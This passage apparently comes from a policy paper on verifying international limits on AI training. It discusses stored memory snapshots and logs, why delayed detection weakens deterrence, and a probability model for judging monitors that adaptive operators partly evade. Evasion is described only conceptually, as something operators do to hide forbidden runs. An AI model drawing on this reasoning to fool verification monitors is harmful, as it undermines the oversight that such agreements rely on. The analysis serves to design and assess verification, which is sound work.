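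Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, which would contain part of the model they were training. They estimate this would take one to five years to develop. The verifier could later re-run parts of the declared training to see whether they reproduce the snapshots. It could also check whether the model had memorised the data it was supposed to have just seen.

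What the verifier stores limits what it can discover later. If it keeps a full snapshot, future investigators can run tests that don't exist yet, as they can with a stored urine sample. Hashes alone allow no new tests, so a verifier that keeps only hashes needs an agreement that requires operators to keep the data and treats a missing file as a violation. Neither approach helps if the operator forged the evidence before it was stored.

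Late detection also can't undo the violation. Officials can reassign an athlete's medal, but nobody can take back what a state learned from a forbidden model or the better models it used that model to build.

Delay also weakens deterrence. In the earlier payoff example, a cheater with the weak strategy expected to gain 2. Suppose stored logs give a 50% chance of later exposing a violation that initially goes undetected, and exposure carries a penalty of 10. The cheater initially escapes detection 60% of the time, so the expected payoff falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, to −1, and the cheater complies. If the penalty is distant enough that the cheater discounts it by half, the payoff falls by only 1.5, to 0.5, and cheating is worthwhile again.

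Verifiers could test how far to rely on stored evidence by recording a set of hidden training runs now and giving the recordings, mixed with ordinary ones, to the builders of each new monitor. This would show what share of the hidden runs later monitors find and how long it takes. Stored logs could make up for a weak monitor in many agreements if later monitors usually found the runs within months, but would mainly support punishment if it took five years.

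### Low figures and useful layers

Suppose an adaptive test finds an evasion that a monitor catches only 40% of the time, and a government cancels the monitor as a result. Cheaters can then train at full speed without the evasion, whereas evading similar monitors had reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The monitor would also have caught careless cheaters. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often use malware detectors they know a motivated attacker could fool, and that a faulty detector can still be useful if the features it relies on are hard to change.

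This is a strong objection to rejecting every layer whose worst-case figure falls below a fixed standard, but a government can plan for the worst case without doing that. It can work out the cheater's best response with and without the monitor, including the burden of evasion, and keep the monitor if the difference is worth the price.

A deeper objection is that the worst case may be unlikely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes an approach in which the defender gives each possible attack a probability, which may depend on the defence, and chooses the defence with the best expected result. The simplest version has two kinds of cheater. With probability *p* the cheater is adaptive and uses the weakest strategy, and otherwise it behaves like the violations in the static test. The estimate is then

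*D* = (1 − *p*) × static rate + *p* × worst-case rate.

Testers found a strategy with a detection rate of 0.40 against the earlier layer, which had a static rate of 0.95. They may have missed a better evasion, so the last column shows the estimate if the true worst-case detection rate is zero.

| Chance that the cheater is adaptive | Estimate if the worst case is 0.40 | Estimate if the worst case is 0 |
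|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0 |

The government doesn't need to know *p* exactly, because many disagreements about its value won't affect the decision. If the government needs a detection rate of at least 0.80 and the worst case is 0.40, it can rely on the layer only if it thinks the chance of an adaptive cheater is below 27%. If a detection rate of 0.50 is enough, the limit is 82%.

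However, *p* is easy to underestimate, because the layer deters non-adaptive operators more than adaptive ones. If 100 operators would like to break the rule and 25 of them are adaptive, the layer might deter 60 of the other 75 but none of the adaptive ones. Of the 40 who still break the rule, 25 are adaptive, so *p* is 63% rather than 25%, and the detection rate is 0.61 rather than 0.81.

Deterrence depends on the detection rate the cheater believes in, which may be higher or lower than the true rate. Suppose the cheater has found the weak strategy but thinks there is only an even chance that it will work as it did in rehearsal, and expects a detection rate of 0.95 if it doesn't. The cheater therefore estimates an overall rate of about 0.68, expects to lose 3.5 by cheating, and complies, although the true rate is 0.40. The Chilean fish vendors likewise sold less hake when they couldn't predict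 the inspections.

This kind of doubt is useful but fragile, since more rehearsal or one leaked document could remove it. It also doesn't help the other parties to the agreement, who want to know, before they limit their own AI projects, whether a violation would be detected. To tell them, a government should use the detection rate it expects if the cheater's rehearsals are accurate.

The best evidence about *p* would be signs of preparation, such as an operator buying copies of the verifier's sensors, hiring people who have studied them, or running workloads that seem designed to probe a monitor. Without such evidence, a verifier might reasonably assign a low *p* to a small company with little to gain. It should assign one close to 100% to a state that owns the same chips, can use AI to search for weaknesses and has years to prepare.
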